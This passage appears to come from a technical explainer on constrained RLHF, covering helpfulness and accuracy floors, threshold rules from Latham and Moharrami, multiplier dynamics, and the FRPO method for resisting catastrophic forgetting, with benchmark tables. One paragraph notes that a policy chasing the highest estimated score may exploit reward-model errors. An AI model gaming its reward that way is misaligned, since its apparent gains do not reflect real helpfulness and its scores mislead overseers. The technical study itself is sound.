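With a cap of 5%, the safety-trained Llama model's rate of 78.6% would no longer set the standard, because it is far above the cap. If the reference model's rate were 0.1% and the tolerance were 0.1 percentage points, the policy would have to stay at or below 0.2%.

The cost is that a reference below the floor no longer satisfies the rule, and someone must then find out whether any model can.

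Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use a threshold that avoids this difficulty in a simple setting. They maximise a safety score, minus a KL penalty, while requiring average helpfulness to reach

reference score + 0.7 · (greedy score − reference score)

The greedy policy always chooses the response with the highest estimated helpfulness. The threshold is set at 70% of the improvement from the reference policy to the greedy policy. In the experiment, the reference scored −0.887 and the threshold was −0.647, which implies a score of about −0.545 for the greedy policy.

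The greedy policy itself exceeds the threshold, so the requirement can be met on the prompts used to set it. If the developer recalculates the threshold, adding a constant to every score or doubling every score leaves the requirement unchanged. Adding a constant also doesn't affect a requirement to beat the reference by a fixed margin, but doubling the scores does.

However, the rule measures improvement relative to the available responses. If all of them are poor, going 70% of the way to the best still gives poor responses. Latham and Moharrami note that their threshold is not a minimum calibrated to an external standard.

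The experiment gave each prompt only two stored responses, so finding the better-scoring one was trivial. But a language model can write almost anything, so the response with the highest estimated score may exploit an error in the reward model. The policy would then have to achieve 70% of an improvement that exists only in the reward model's estimates.

### Starting below the floor

A model that starts below the accuracy floor will train differently depending on how the method enforces the floor. CRT would take only repair steps until accuracy reached the floor, and responses might not get shorter in the meantime. A primal-dual method would raise its multiplier and could overshoot, while training with a fixed weight would not adjust for the floor.

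Latham and Moharrami deliberately start with a reference policy whose average helpfulness is 0.239 below their threshold. For any multiplier λ, the best policy is the usual KL-penalised solution with safety + λ · helpfulness as the reward, which they can calculate directly. They start with λ at zero and raise it while average helpfulness is below the threshold, which moves probability towards more helpful responses. After 1,000 steps, the shortfall had fallen to 0.0006. The safety score had also improved, from −1.90 to −1.60, so in this case raising helpfulness didn't require giving up safety. On separate test prompts, the policy met the threshold.

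These scores come from the learned reward models, so they don't show that people would find the responses safer or more helpful. The successful run also used a step size that the convergence proof doesn't cover. The theory's basic step size would be about 0.00002 here. With that step size, even if the shortfall had stayed at 0.239, the multiplier λ would have reached only about 0.005 after 1,000 steps. A model can therefore remain below a reachable floor for a long time just because λ grows too slowly.

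A more cautious version of the algorithm allows for errors in the learned helpfulness score. It raises the threshold by the largest likely error, then checks whether the greedy policy exceeds the raised threshold. If not, the algorithm stops without returning a policy. Otherwise it finds one value of λ that is too small and one that is large enough, repeatedly halves the interval between them, and returns the policy for the larger value in the final interval.

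The guarantee covers only average helpfulness over a known set of prompts, not helpfulness on individual prompts or after users start sending different kinds of prompts. It also requires exact averages over all possible responses, which nobody can calculate for an ordinary language model.

For a model that starts far below the floor, the simplest solution is to repair it before training it to give shorter responses. Otherwise, a run meant to save tokens may use its whole training budget on repairs. The developer first trains for accuracy or safety alone, with a limit on the number of steps in case the floor is out of reach. If the model reaches the floor, the developer freezes that version and uses it as the reference for shortening.

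### Preparing a model for later training

All of these rules depend on the next developer applying them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to make the model itself harder to damage. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), trains a policy π to keep a high reward even after someone else has fine-tuned it into a new policy Q:

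maximise over π: [lowest E_Q[r] for any Q with KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The budget ρ limits how far the later training can move the model. No one has to simulate that training, because the worst possible Q has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−r/λ) and rescales, where a smaller λ represents a more damaging change. For a fixed λ, the average reward in the usual objective then becomes

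−λ · log E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

When λ is very large, the objective is just the average reward, and FRPO becomes GRPO. When λ is smaller, the objective also penalises variation in reward among responses to the same prompt.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ = 2, the worst-case Q multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.65. If the policy solves a problem half the time, its accuracy falls to 38%. If it solves the problem every time, its accuracy stays at 100%, because there are no wrong answers for Q to make more likely.

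FRPO therefore favours consistency, which can mean losing the ability to solve some problems. With two problems, a policy that solves each half the time scores 0.44, while one that always solves the first and never solves the second scores 0.50, even though their average accuracy is the same. A developer who cares about losses on individual prompts would still have to check for them.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with both methods and then fine-tuned the results on 25,000 programming examples. These are some of the results, with MBPP+ as the programming test:

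| | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | MBPP+ before | MBPP+ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 57.1% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 57.9% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 57.9% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.6% | 57.9% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 57.7% | 61.7% |

A developer who checked only programming would have approved the GRPO model, which gained five points in programming but lost 31 in mathematics. Its final mathematics score was well below the 56.6% that the model had scored before any of this training. With λ = 2, FRPO limited the mathematics loss to 8.5 points while sacrificing almost no programming performance.

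Safety followed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, models that had received safety training with FRPO refused more harmful requests than those trained with GRPO. The FRPO-trained Mistral model learned the new task about as well as its GRPO counterpart, scoring 56.2% on GSM8K compared with 55.5%, so it didn't refuse more harmful requests just because it had learned less.

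λ needs to suit the reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate it as the reward's standard deviation divided by √(2ρ). They measured how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model and found that most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token. For their safety reward, this gives a λ between about 0.09 and 0.35, and 0.2 worked well. The reward for mathematics varies about ten times as much, which pointed to the value of 2. The agreement is useful in practice but is weak support for the theory, which defines ρ over whole responses. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token amounts to 4 nats over 200 tokens.

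FRPO also does not limit how much damage a later developer can do. Sabbaghi and colleagues used parameter-efficient fine-tuning for the programming stage because updating all the parameters had substantially reduced performance in mathematics. FRPO preserves whatever the original reward measured, so if that reward favoured a fault, the training could make the fault harder to remove.
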